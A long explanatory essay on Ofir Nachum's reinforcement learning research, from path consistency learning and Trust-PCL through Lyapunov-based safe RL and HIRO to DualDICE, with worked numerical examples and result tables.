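# Ofir Nachum: from reinforcement learning at Google Brain to OpenAI

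## From MIT to the Google Brain Residency, up to mid-2017

Ofir Nachum is a machine-learning researcher who works mostly on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. He joined Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, through a one-year training programme in 2016, stayed for several years, and later moved to OpenAI. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 54 conference papers from 2017 to 2024.

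### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A toy example covers most of the background terms in his papers. A cart stands in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charger in C. The cart's cell is the *state*, and a move left or right is the *action*. Reaching C gives a *reward* of 1 and ends the run. Every other move gives 0, and moving left from A hits the wall and leaves the cart there. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Always moving right is one policy, and choosing the direction by a fair coin toss in every cell is another.

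Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a *discount* of, say, 0.9 for every step of delay. The *value function* gives the expected total discounted reward from a state under a given policy. Under "always right" the cart earns its 1 on the second move from A, so A has a value of 0.9. The value of A falls to about 0.65 under the coin toss, because the cart takes longer to arrive. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of an RL problem.

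Suppose someone wants to use a log of the coin-tossing cart to estimate how well the "always right" policy would do. This is *off-policy learning*, which means learning about one policy from experience gathered by another. An on-policy method can use only data from its current policy, so it needs fresh data after every update, which is hard to collect on a physical robot.

Around 2016, most RL algorithms belonged to one of two families. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate how much reward each action will lead to and pick the action with the highest estimate. They can learn off-policy, but they are often unstable when the estimates come from a neural network. Policy-based methods such as REINFORCE adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when a good reward follows it. They are more stable, but they are on-policy and need a lot of data. In much of his early work,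 Nachum tried to combine the advantages of both.

### Education and early jobs

Little information is available about Nachum's life before Google. The Org's *Ofir Nachum*, an undated profile on a website of company organisation charts, lists bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from MIT. It also lists the question-and-answer site Quora and the trading firms Jump Trading and Five Rings Capital among his employers. It mentions jobs as a machine-learning software engineer and an algorithmic trading intern, but gives no years and does not match the jobs to companies.

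*Arboral satisfaction* (Demaine, Ganesan and colleagues, 2017) is firmer evidence of Nachum's early work on algorithms. He wrote the five-page paper with nine others, including the MIT computer scientist Erik Demaine. A set of points in the plane is arborally satisfied if any two of its points that share neither a row nor a column are opposite corners of a rectangle containing a third point of the set. The idea comes from the theory of binary search trees. The paper appeared in November 2017, more than a year after Nachum had started at Google, but its subject is far from everything he was publishing there, so the work is probably older.

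### The residency

Google launched the Brain Residency in October 2015 as a twelve-month start to a research career, and the first group arrived in June 2016 (Dean and Phillips, 2017, *Google Brain Residency Program*). Some residents came straight from a first degree, some had doctorates, and others had spent years in industry. Google (2018) later counted 27 residents in the class. Dean and Phillips mark residents with an asterisk in their list of papers, and Nachum has one on three entries: a workshop poster about memory in neural networks and two submissions to the 2017 ICLR conference.

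How residents found mentors is clearer for later classes than for Nachum's. For the class due to start in 2018, Google described two weeks of orientation and introductory lessons, then a one-week project. Meanwhile, residents would choose a longer project from a list or propose their own, and that choice determined their mentor. Colin Raffel, who was in the first class with Nachum, recalls a looser arrangement in which various people acted as his "advisor". He remembers the days as similar to those of a PhD, except that he could run an experiment on dozens or even hundreds of graphics processors.

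None of these accounts names Nachum's own mentors, so his co-authors are the closest evidence of who they were. He worked on reinforcement learning with Mohammad Norouzi and Dale Schuurmans (who also held a post at the University of Alberta), and on memory with Łukasz Kaiser and Samy Bengio. This split fits how the conference organiser RE-WORK introduced him for an interview, as a "Research Resident" working on sequence-to-sequence models and reinforcement learning.

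### Exploring where the policy is wrong

The first of the residency papers, *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans, 2016), deals with exploration in problems where a policy must usually get a long sequence of actions exactly right to earn any reward. The standard remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the policy keeps trying different actions. But the bonus encourages every neglected sequence equally, and in a long task nearly all of those sequences are useless.

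Their method, UREX, directs the search toward "under-appreciated" action sequences, which earn more reward than their probability would suggest. For each problem, the policy produces ten sequences. UREX scores each one by its reward divided by a temperature τ, minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave it, so under-appreciated sequences score high. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the update raises the probability of each sequence according to its weight, on top of the ordinary REINFORCE update. If two sequences earn the same reward but one has probability 0.5 and the other 0.01, the rarer one gets about 98% of their combined weight.

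Under entropy regularisation, the best possible policy gives each sequence a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). REINFORCE with an entropy bonus moves towards that policy but tends to settle on one good solution and ignore others. To counter this, UREX adds a term that approximates the distance to the best policy measured in the opposite direction, which penalises a policy for giving any high-reward sequence too little probability.

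Nachum and his coauthors tested the method on five tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of RL problems, and on a binary search task of their own. In the Gym tasks, the policy moves a pointer over a hidden tape and writes symbols. It receives a reward of 1 for each correct symbol and −0.5 for the first mistake, which ends the attempt. For each method, the table shows how many of five runs succeeded at its best settings, then what share of 60 runs succeeded across a grid of settings.

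| Task | Q-learning, of 5 | REINFORCE with entropy, of 5 | UREX, of 5 | REINFORCE at its best temperature, of 60 | UREX, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Remove duplicates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 73.3% | 100.0% |
| Repeat copy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 11.6% | 18.3% |
| Reverse | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10.0% | 16.6% |
| Addition (base 3) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1.6% | 30.0% |
| Binary search | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.6% | 20.0% |

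If anything, the comparison favors the baselines. REINFORCE had four temperature options while UREX had only one, and Q-learning received its reward at each step while the other two received only the total. UREX still did worse on plain copying, the easiest task.

Addition was the main result, since the authors knew of no earlier RL method without a model of its environment that had solved it. Of the 60 UREX policies, 18 passed the success threshold, but only five went on to add 2,000-digit numbers without an observed error, after training on sequences of at most 33 characters. Most of the "successful" policies had therefore not learned a fully general procedure. This was clearer still in binary search, where the policies that solved the task began by halving the range and then switched to checking cells one by one.

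*Learning to Remember Rare Events* (Kaiser, Roy and colleagues, 2017), to which Kaiser and Nachum contributed equally, has less to do with the rest of his career. It adds a memory module to a neural network. The module is a large lookup table that stores the network's internal activations for past examples with the correct answers. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored activation and returns the matching answer, so it can learn from a single example. On an artificial task that required memorising a random function of about 16,000 numbers, the module raised accuracy from 12.2% to 71.3%. In English-to-German translation it made almost no difference on average (a score of 23.29 against 23.25), although the system did correctly translate "Dostoevsky" as "Dostojewski" with the module.

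### Path consistency learning

In February 2017 came the main theoretical result of the residency. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, began with the entropy-regularised objective, which for a policy π has the recursive form

O(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) ( r(s, a) − τ log π(a | s) + γ O(s′) )

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount, and s′ is the next state. The term −log π(a | s) is large for improbable actions, so the objective favors policies that still give those actions some probability, and τ sets how strongly. When τ is zero, this is the ordinary objective.

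For any τ above zero the best policy and its value function V have an explicit form:

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp( (r(s, a) + γ V(s′)) / τ )

π(a | s) = exp( (r(s, a) + γ V(s′) − V(s)) / τ )

The first line is a softened maximum over the actions. Taking logarithms in the second line and rearranging gives

V(s) − γ V(s′) = r(s, a) − τ log π(a | s)

This is true of every action, good or bad. It therefore also holds along a chain of actions. Write it down for each step, discount each line by its position and add them up, and all the values in the middle cancel:

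V(s₀) − γᵗ V(sₜ) = Σ γⁱ ( r(sᵢ, aᵢ) − τ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) ), for i from 0 to t − 1

The value at the start of any path, minus the discounted value at its end, equals the discounted sum of each step's reward minus the temperature times the action's log-probability. Nachum and his co-authors also proved that if a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step equation for all states and actions, they are the optimal pair. An algorithm can therefore look for the optimal pair by trying to satisfy the equation.

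A single choice between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, illustrates the equation. The run ends after the choice, so the final value is 0. Then V = log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313, and the best policy picks the actions with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. For the good action, the right-hand side is 1 − log 0.731 = 1 + 0.313 = 1.313. For the bad one, it is 0 − log 0.269 = 1.313. Both match V because the log-probability term is larger for the bad action by exactly 1, the difference in reward. Q-learning's equation has no such term. It would set the state's value to 1, the larger of the two rewards, and a record of someone taking the bad action would give no information about that value.

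The algorithm, path consistency learning (PCL), uses one neural network for the policy and another for the values. For a stretch of recorded experience, it computes C, the right side of the path equation minus the left, and adjusts both networks to reduce ½C². In the example, suppose the value estimate is already 1.313 but the policy still picks each action half the time. C is then +0.380 for the good action and −0.620 for the bad one. The policy update is proportional to C, so it makes the good action more probable and the bad one less so.

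The same equation lets PCL learn from old data, because it depends on the probabilities the current policy assigns to the actions on a path, not on the policy that produced the path. Earlier methods that learned over several steps from another policy's experience typically had to reweight the data to correct for the mismatch. PCL stores past runs in a replay buffer and trains on them alongside new ones. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that the equation holds only on average in environments with random transitions, so squaring the gap on single samples gives a biased estimate of the error. Q-learning has the same problem.

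Nachum and his coauthors also showed how both families fit within PCL. With τ near zero and no replay buffer, PCL becomes a slight variant of advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-based algorithm. A version that uses one network for both policy and values and trains on single steps becomes a soft form of Q-learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, also describes soft Q-learning, which another group published at about the same time, as a one-step special case of PCL.

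The experiments are less impressive than the theory, mainly because the tasks were small: an artificial decision tree of depth 20, the Gym tape tasks, and a harder form of addition without the usual progression from short inputs to long ones. PCL beat an implementation of Q-learning on all of them. Its advantage over A3C, a widely used actor-critic method, was hard to see on copying and reversing but clear on the addition tasks. Another test bears directly on the claim about off-policy data. For the hardest tasks, Nachum and his coauthors permanently stored ten expert runs in the replay buffer and always gave them the highest sampling priority. Performance improved greatly, even though each training batch held 400 runs, and the expert data needed no correction for having come from another policy.

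### Trust-PCL and the end of the residency

In July 2017, *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this work would carry over from tapes and symbols to the simulated robots on which most RL researchers compared their methods. The baseline was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which stays stable by limiting how far each update can move the policy from the previous one. TRPO is on-policy, and in these experiments most of its updates each used 25,000 steps of new experience.

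Trust-PCL gets a similar limit by adding a penalty, with weight λ, for drifting away from an older copy of the policy. Such a penalty amounts to a change in the rewards plus a higher temperature, so the PCL theorem still applies. The bracket in the path equation becomes

r − (τ + λ) log π + λ log π_old

and the rest of the algorithm stays much as it was. Instead of choosing λ by hand, the user sets the largest drift to allow, and the program searches for a λ that fits, using the last 100 episodes. The derivation of that step assumes away randomness and discounting. The authors admit that their experiments violate these assumptions and report that it worked anyway.

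Trust-PCL alternated between ten steps of new experience and one update from the replay buffer. Its best average reward within ten million steps was 7,057 on the running task HalfCheetah, against 4,344 for the team's own version of TRPO, and 6,104 against 4,348 on the four-legged Ant. The two were close on Swimmer and Hopper. On Walker2d, Trust-PCL scored 5,027 to TRPO's 2,838, but another researcher's version of TRPO had reached 6,029, and Nachum and colleagues warn that differences in set-up between implementations rule out definitive claims. Their learning curves average the best four of five runs, which hides the occasional failure. The better evidence comes from comparing Trust-PCL with a nearly on-policy version of itself, which also reached good rewards but needed far more experience.

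Training became less stable as Nachum and his coauthors loosened the limit on drift. Because plain PCL has no such limit, they concluded that it would fail on these tasks. The exploration bonus hardly mattered, and many of the best results came with its weight, τ, set to zero. The objective is then reward minus a penalty for leaving a reference policy. Developers who fine-tune language models with RL commonly use an objective of that form, but they can optimize it with ordinary policy gradients, so the shared objective doesn't show that they train on the path equation.

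The first class finished that same month. *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) reports that many of its members stayed at Google Brain as full-time employees, but does not name them. Nachum was evidently one of them, because his three earlier papers carry a footnote about the residency, while *Trust-PCL* gives his affiliation simply as Google Brain.

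## Safe and hierarchical reinforcement learning at Google Brain, 2017 to 2019

Nachum probably went from resident to permanent researcher around July 2017, when his residency class finished, though the date is not documented. Over the next two years, he worked with Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, who were at DeepMind in 2018, on keeping RL systems safe while they learn. He also worked with Sergey Levine, Shixiang Gu and Honglak Lee, his colleagues at Google Brain, on tasks that need a long series of different movements.

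Both collaborations published their first papers in February 2018, according to dblp. Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh wrote *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018), which adapted path consistency learning to a different measure of randomness. Levine and Nachum, with others, wrote a comparison of off-policy methods for robotic grasping. The main paper of each collaboration followed in May. Nachum later worked with Chow on DualDICE and with Levine on D4RL, two projects about learning from recorded data.

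### Constrained MDPs

A robot that learns by trial and error may damage itself or its surroundings along the way. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treated this as a constrained MDP, an established model that adds a second, separate cost to an ordinary MDP. They wrote the task itself as a cost to minimise, so the problem reads

minimise C(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d₀

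Here C(π) is the expected total task cost, such as the number of moves, of following policy π from the starting state. D(π) is the expected total of a safety cost d, such as the number of collisions, and d₀ is the limit on D(π). The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a policy can count as safe and still exceed d₀ in some runs.

The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which adds the safety cost to the task cost with a weight λ. Training raises λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is under the limit. Suppose a robot can take a short route through one obstacle or a detour that costs four more moves, and the limit is an average of 0.5 obstacles per run. The best permitted policy takes each route half the time. But the policy with the lowest combined cost always takes the short route when λ is below 4, which breaks the limit, and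 always takes the detour when λ is above 4, which leaves the allowance unused.

Training therefore has to search for the right λ, and the robot learns an unsafe policy whenever the current value is too low. The Lagrangian method is safe only once it has converged. That is enough in a simulator, where only the final policy matters, but a real robot can break during training.

### Safety as a budget

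Chow and his coauthors borrowed a tool from control theory, the Lyapunov function. Engineers use such functions to prove that a system is stable, by finding an energy-like quantity that never rises. In the 2018 paper, the function L works as a safety budget for each state. Its construction starts from a baseline policy that already respects the limit. L is never negative, it is zero once the run has ended, and it must meet two conditions:

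L(x₀) ≤ d₀

d(x) + E[ L(x′) ] ≤ L(x), for every state x before the end

Here x₀ is the starting state, and E[ L(x′) ] is the average budget of the next state under the baseline policy. The first condition keeps the starting budget within the limit. The second ensures each state's budget covers the cost there plus the budget needed afterwards.

If another policy also meets the second condition, its expected total cost from x can't exceed L(x), because the same inequality applies in every later state until the run ends and the budget is zero. Its expected total cost from the starting state is therefore at most d₀. This turns one limit on the whole run into a separate limit in each state, which is easy to handle because it is linear in the action probabilities.

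The baseline's own expected safety cost is a valid L, but it may leave little room for improvement. Chow and colleagues therefore added an allowance ε(x) for each visit to state x, and defined L(x) as the expected total of d + ε from x under the baseline. They used a linear program to maximise the sum of the allowances while keeping L(x₀) within d₀. The solution puts the entire allowance on the state that the baseline visits least.

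A simpler option is to give every step the same allowance, the unused budget divided by the expected length of a run. If the limit is 5 obstacle hits and the baseline averages one hit in a 40-step run, the allowance is (5 − 1)/40 = 0.1. In each state, the new policy may then depart from the baseline as long as this raises the expected number of hits by no more than 0.1.

*Safe policy iteration* repeats this process, using each new policy as the next baseline. In each round, it computes L and the task values for the current policy, then picks the action probabilities in each state that minimise the expected task cost within the allowance. Chow and colleagues proved that each new policy is safe if the previous one was, and that it does at least as well as the previous one at the task. *Safe value iteration* also keeps every policy safe, but it updates running estimates of the task cost instead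 of fully evaluating each policy.

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best safe policy. Chow and his coauthors proved that the allowed set contains this policy if the baseline is close enough to it and the allowances match that distance. But checking these conditions requires a good estimate of the baseline's distance from the best safe policy, which is not yet known.

### Grid worlds and robots

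In the first tests, an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid to a destination in as few moves as possible while passing through obstacles at most five times on average, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. When the algorithms were given the grid's rules in advance, safe policy iteration found safe and efficient policies at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. Safe value iteration was also safe, but its routes got worse as obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to break the limit at higher densities. Older methods that replace the limit with a stricter one were safe but barely improved on the cautious baseline.

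Chow and colleagues then tested neural-network versions of their algorithms that had no model of the grid and received only the agent's position or an image of the map. Once these versions found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe. The Lagrangian versions often earned less reward and broke the limit more during training, even after an extensive search for a good λ. However, every run in this comparison started from a random policy, so the theorem's main assumption did not hold at the start. The results therefore support the claim that the method stays safe after finding a safe policy, but they don't show that it is safe from the first step.

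Robots need continuous actions, such as a wheel speed or the torque on a joint, and they have too many states to solve a small optimisation problem in each. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, offered two ways around this. One projects the policy's parameters back onto the safe set after each update. The other, action projection, adds a safety layer to the policy network. The network proposes an action, and the layer replaces it with the nearest action a that satisfies

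g · (a − a_B) ≤ ε

where a_B is the baseline's action and g measures how quickly the expected safety cost rises as the action changes. With a single limit, the answer has a closed form: if the proposal breaks the inequality, the layer subtracts just enough of g to restore it. (The printed formula has a plus sign where the algebra needs a minus.) Say the baseline's action is 0, the network proposes 2, g is 0.5 and ε is 0.4. Any action up to 0.8 is allowed, so the layer changes 2 to 0.8.

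The simulated tasks included a running robot with a speed limit, a point that had to circle without leaving a strip, and robots that collected objects while avoiding bombs. The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the safety cost below its limit, while the Lagrangian method left it fluctuating around the limit. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and exceeded the limit less.

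In the harder navigation task, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal it could not see while keeping the total impact energy of its collisions below 100. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal within that limit more often than the others, but every method, including theirs, settled on an average impact energy above it. Chow and colleagues attributed this to approximation error, randomness in the task and an overly strict threshold. They also ran the action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot, which drove 500 metres through an office, avoided people and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. It wobbled in a way the simulated robot had not, probably because its wheels slipped. The demonstration used only one policy, so it is weak evidence of whether the Lyapunov method beats the alternatives on real hardware.

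The navigation result shows how much the guarantee depends on its assumptions. The proof needs accurate values for L, but a neural network only estimates them. The continuous version also replaces exact inequalities with linear approximations, and parameter projection averages the limits over sampled states. The method includes a recovery step that reduces the safety cost after a violation, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee were exact.

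The method also needs a safe policy to start from. One can train a policy only to minimise the safety cost, but doing that by trial and error again risks unsafe behaviour during training. Someone also has to define the cost. If it covers only collision energy, the method does nothing to stop a robot from blocking a fire exit.

### Safe RL since then

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) used a Lyapunov function built from a safe policy to gradually expand the set of states known to be safe, but they returned to Lagrangian relaxation for high-dimensional systems. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Lagrangian approach as the typical way to solve constrained MDPs. Researchers have also improved this approach, for example with controllers that damp the swings in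 λ.

Researchers still use the constrained MDP and still aim for safety during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses the same model and requires the policy to be safe in every training episode. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the two projections alongside later methods that put Lyapunov conditions into the reward or the training loss. The projection step is still in use, but the Lyapunov approach has not replaced the Lagrangian penalty it was meant to improve on. The closest recent successor, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), uses a Lagrangian penalty during training and then, when the system runs, a closed-form projection based on a learned Lyapunov function.

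### HIRO

By 2018 a simulated robot could learn to run through RL, but not to walk to a block, push it into a gap and cross over it. Hierarchical RL splits such a task between a higher level that sets short-term goals and a lower level that carries them out. Nachum worked on this approach with Levine, Gu and Lee. Their 2018 paper, *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, presented HIRO, a method intended to train both levels at once from old as well as new experience.

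It works as follows:

1. Every few steps (ten in later experiments), the higher level receives the state s and sets a goal g. The goal is a desired *change* in the position of the robot's body and limbs, so the target is s + g.
2. At every step, the lower level receives the state and the goal and chooses the torques on the joints.
3. The lower level's reward is minus the distance between the new state s′ and the target, or −‖s + g − s′‖. It gets this reward whether or not the robot makes progress on the task.
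4. The goal then becomes s + g − s′, which keeps the target in the same place as the robot moves.
5. The higher level's reward is the total task reward over the whole stretch.

If a robot on a line is at position 2 and its goal is +3, its target is position 5. If it then moves to 2.5, it is still 2.5 short of the target, so the lower level's reward is −2.5 and the goal becomes +2.5.

Both levels keep their experience in a replay buffer, but the higher level's records go out of date as the lower level improves. Early in training, the higher level might set a goal of +3 and the poorly trained lower level might move the robot by only 1. Later, the same goal might move it by 3. Training the higher level on the old record would then give it a false estimate of what its goals do.

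HIRO keeps the record but changes its goal, looking for one that would make the *current* lower level take the recorded actions. It tests ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually happened, and eight random goals near that change. For each one, HIRO compares the recorded actions with those the current lower level would choose, and it keeps the candidate with the smallest total squared difference. In the example, the new goal would probably be close to +1. The states and task rewards stay the same because they did happen.

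Nachum and his coauthors tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged "ant". In Ant Gather, it collects apples worth 1 point and avoids bombs worth −1. Ant Maze is a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a block stands in the way. Walking straight ahead pushes the block to where it shuts off the target, so the ant must go around and push it aside. In Ant Fall, the ant must push a block into a chasm to make a bridge. The table shows the result of the best policy that each method found within ten million steps, averaged over ten runs.

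| Method | Ant Gather, points | Ant Maze, success | Ant Push, success | Ant Fall, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| FeUdal Networks, full version | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FeUdal Networks, higher-level update only | 0.41 | 0% | 56% | 1% |
| SNN4HRL | 1.92 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| VIME | 1.42 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

FeUdal Networks and SNN4HRL are earlier hierarchical methods, and VIME is a non-hierarchical exploration method. The gap is large, but the comparison with FeUdal Networks needs some caution because its official code was not available. Nachum and colleagues instead built its main features into their own program. One of those features, setting goals in a learned representation instead of the raw state, alone reduced success on the maze, push and fall tasks to zero. Their explanation is that raw positions give the lower level a useful reward before any representation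 has formed.

Tests that removed parts of HIRO gave more mixed results. Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks, and relabelling clearly helped only on Ant Push and Ant Fall. On Ant Gather, a version that trained the lower level first and then froze it beat full HIRO, so the team concluded that their relabelling correction was still imperfect. A single policy without hierarchy made almost no progress.

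Later work kept HIRO's basic design but changed other parts of the method. *SHIRO* (2022) still called HIRO state of the art and made it learn faster by adding an entropy bonus. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) identified a flaw in the relabelling. Even with the best new goal, the current lower level would not repeat the old actions exactly, so it would drift from the recorded states and the errors would add up.

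### Why hierarchy helped

A flat policy, meaning one without levels, can be optimal in an MDP where it sees the full state, even though the single policy's failure suggested that these tasks need a hierarchy. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated where hierarchy's advantage came from. Levine, Gu and Lee were again co-authors.

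They separated four possible benefits of hierarchy. It might make training easier, either because its decisions cover longer stretches of time or because its actions, such as "go there", are more meaningful than joint torques. It might also improve exploration for the same two reasons. They ran the tests on Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant had to push a small block to a target.

HIRO normally uses the same ten-step interval for training the higher level and for collecting experience, but Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. For training, any interval longer than one step worked about equally well. For collecting experience, longer intervals helped on three of the four tasks, but even a one-step interval often led to some progress. Interval length therefore could not explain most of the gap.

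Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's, so it could learn from HIRO's exploration. It also used multi-step rewards, learning from the total reward over three steps instead of one. The shadow agent nearly matched HIRO on every task, with a slight drop on Ant Maze. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but without HIRO's data failed, so the shadow agent's success depended on that data.

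The last comparison removed the hierarchy. In "Explore & Exploit", one flat agent learned the task and another learned to reach random positions, and the program switched between them at intervals. "Switching Ensemble" alternated between five flat agents that all learned the task. Of the four tasks, Explore & Exploit matched HIRO on all but the block maze, and Switching Ensemble matched it on all but Ant Push.

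These results show that HIRO solved tasks in 2018 that existing flat methods could not mostly because it gathered better experience, which much simpler methods could also do. Explore & Exploit still borrows a good deal from HIRO. It keeps an agent that learns to reach positions, so it relies on the designer's knowledge that positions matter. Using separate networks for the different policies was also important, both in HIRO and in the flat alternatives. Nachum and colleagues limited their conclusion to the designs and tasks they tried, and they did not test whether hierarchy helps a robot transfer skills to new tasks.

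Later evidence supports the exploration finding for agents that gather their own data. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents for 40 billion steps on the dungeon game NetHack in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026). Their hierarchical method beat the flat ones, but making its higher level more or less far-sighted had little effect, so they too attributed the gain to exploration. They add that flat methods are still "overwhelmingly the tool of choice" in this kind of RL.

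The 2019 explanation, that hierarchy helps mainly by improving exploration, is harder to apply to offline RL, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchical methods also do better there, although the agent does no exploring. On one large ant maze, a hierarchical method succeeded 90% of the time and a comparable flat one 16%. The hierarchical method did not use multi-step rewards, the other benefit that Nachum and colleagues had identified. Zhou and Kao argue that good actions are easier to recognise, and more common in the data, when the goal is close. They used nearby subgoals to train a single flat policy, which matched or beat the hierarchical methods across 20 datasets. Their results contradict the idea that exploration is the main benefit everywhere, but are consistent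 with the 2019 study's conclusion that the final policy need not have levels.

Park, Frans and colleagues, including Levine, found a stronger case for hierarchy in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). They gave offline methods up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. Multi-step rewards helped on many tasks, as in 2019. But even with that much data, they had no success on the hardest task, which involved moving eight cubes, until they split the policy into levels.

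## Learning from recorded data, 2019 to 2022

From 2019, much of Nachum's work was on offline RL, in which an algorithm learns only from a fixed record of data. Trust-PCL and HIRO could reuse old data, but they also kept collecting new data. Nachum worked on the mathematics of offline RL with Bo Dai, Lihong Li and Yinlam Chow, his co-author on Lyapunov-based safe RL. With George Tucker, another Google colleague, he compared algorithms and built datasets to test them on.

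### Why a fixed record is hard to learn from

Suppose a hospital wants to learn a treatment policy from its records, and its doctors have almost always given severely ill patients drug A. A neural network trained on these records will also estimate how well drug B would work for such patients, but that estimate is mostly guesswork. The policy picks the treatment with the highest estimate, so it favours guesses that are too high. An online agent would try drug B, see the poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline agent never sees that result. The error also spreads to earlier decisions, because their estimated values depend on the estimates for later ones.

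Even checking a policy before using it is hard. A hospital can't let an algorithm experiment on patients, and Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that accurate simulators of people are difficult to build, so the policy has to be checked against data already recorded. The classic method, importance sampling, weights each recorded run by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the policy that collected the data. For each action in the run, it divides the new policy's probability of taking that action by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios together to get the weight.

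Jiang and Xie show the problem with a case of one state and two actions. A fair coin chose each recorded action, and the new policy always takes the first action. Each ratio is then 2 for the first action and 0 for the second. In a run of 20 steps, the weight is about a million if the coin chose the first action every time, and zero otherwise. Only about one run in a million gets the large weight, so the estimate is useless without an enormous dataset, even though half of the recorded steps show what the first action does.

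### DualDICE

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, avoided the multiplication by weighting single steps instead of whole runs. The weight is the *distribution correction*, which says how much more often the target policy would meet a situation and action than the recorded data does:

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

Here d_D(s, a) is the share of the data with state s and action a. The corresponding share for the target policy π counts later visits for less:

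d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), for t from 0 upwards

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Averaging w(s, a) times the reward over the data then gives the target policy's average discounted reward per step. In the coin-toss case the weights are 1/0.5 = 2 and 0/0.5 = 0, however long the runs are.

The difficulty is that nobody has data from the target policy, so d_π is unknown. DualDICE finds the weights by choosing a function ν(s, a) that minimises

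J(ν) = ½ E_D[ ( ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)] )² ] − (1 − γ) E[ ν(s₀, a₀) ]

E_D is an average over the data, s′ is the next state and s₀ is a starting state. The actions a′ and a₀ come from the target policy. The expression inside the square is the *residual*, the gap between ν and its discounted average one step later. With the squared term alone, the best ν would be zero everywhere. The last term pushes ν up at the start, so the best ν leaves a residual equal to w(s, a).

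To see why, start with a simpler problem, which is to choose a number x(s, a) for every state and action that minimises

½ E_D[ x(s, a)² ] − E_π[ x(s, a) ]

where E_π is the average over the target policy's visits. Each pair contributes ½ d_D x² − d_π x. The derivative is zero when d_D x = d_π, so the best x is d_π/d_D, the correction itself. But E_π needs data from the target policy.

Nachum and colleagues therefore defined ν so that x is its residual, x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)]. When x is averaged over the target policy's visits, the −γν term at each step cancels the ν term of the next, much as the middle values cancel in path consistency learning. This leaves only (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)], which can be estimated from starting states and the target policy alone. Since every bounded x corresponds to exactly one ν, the two problems have the same solution.

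In the coin-toss case with a discount of 0, the residual is just ν, and the objective becomes

J = ½ ( ½ν₁² + ½ν₂² ) − ν₁

Setting the derivatives to zero gives ½ν₁ − 1 = 0 and ½ν₂ = 0, so the weights are 2 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 5, the weighted average over the data is ½ × 2 × 1 + ½ × 0 × 5 = 1, which is what the target policy would earn.

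The objective uses only the recorded states, actions and next states, plus the target policy, which is known. It doesn't use the probability with which the original policy chose each action, so the hospital's data could come from dozens of doctors, none of whom could state their own policy as probabilities. But the data must include all the situations the target policy would lead to and the actions it would take in them, so DualDICE can't evaluate drug B for patients who never received it.

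The data usually contain only one next state for each step, so the estimate of the squared term is biased, as it was in PCL. To remove the bias, DualDICE replaces ½x² with the maximum of xζ − ½ζ² over all ζ, which equals ½x² and is reached at ζ = x. A second network learns ζ(s, a) while the first learns ν, and ζ ends up equal to the correction. Training is often unstable, however, because one network minimises the objective while the other maximises it.

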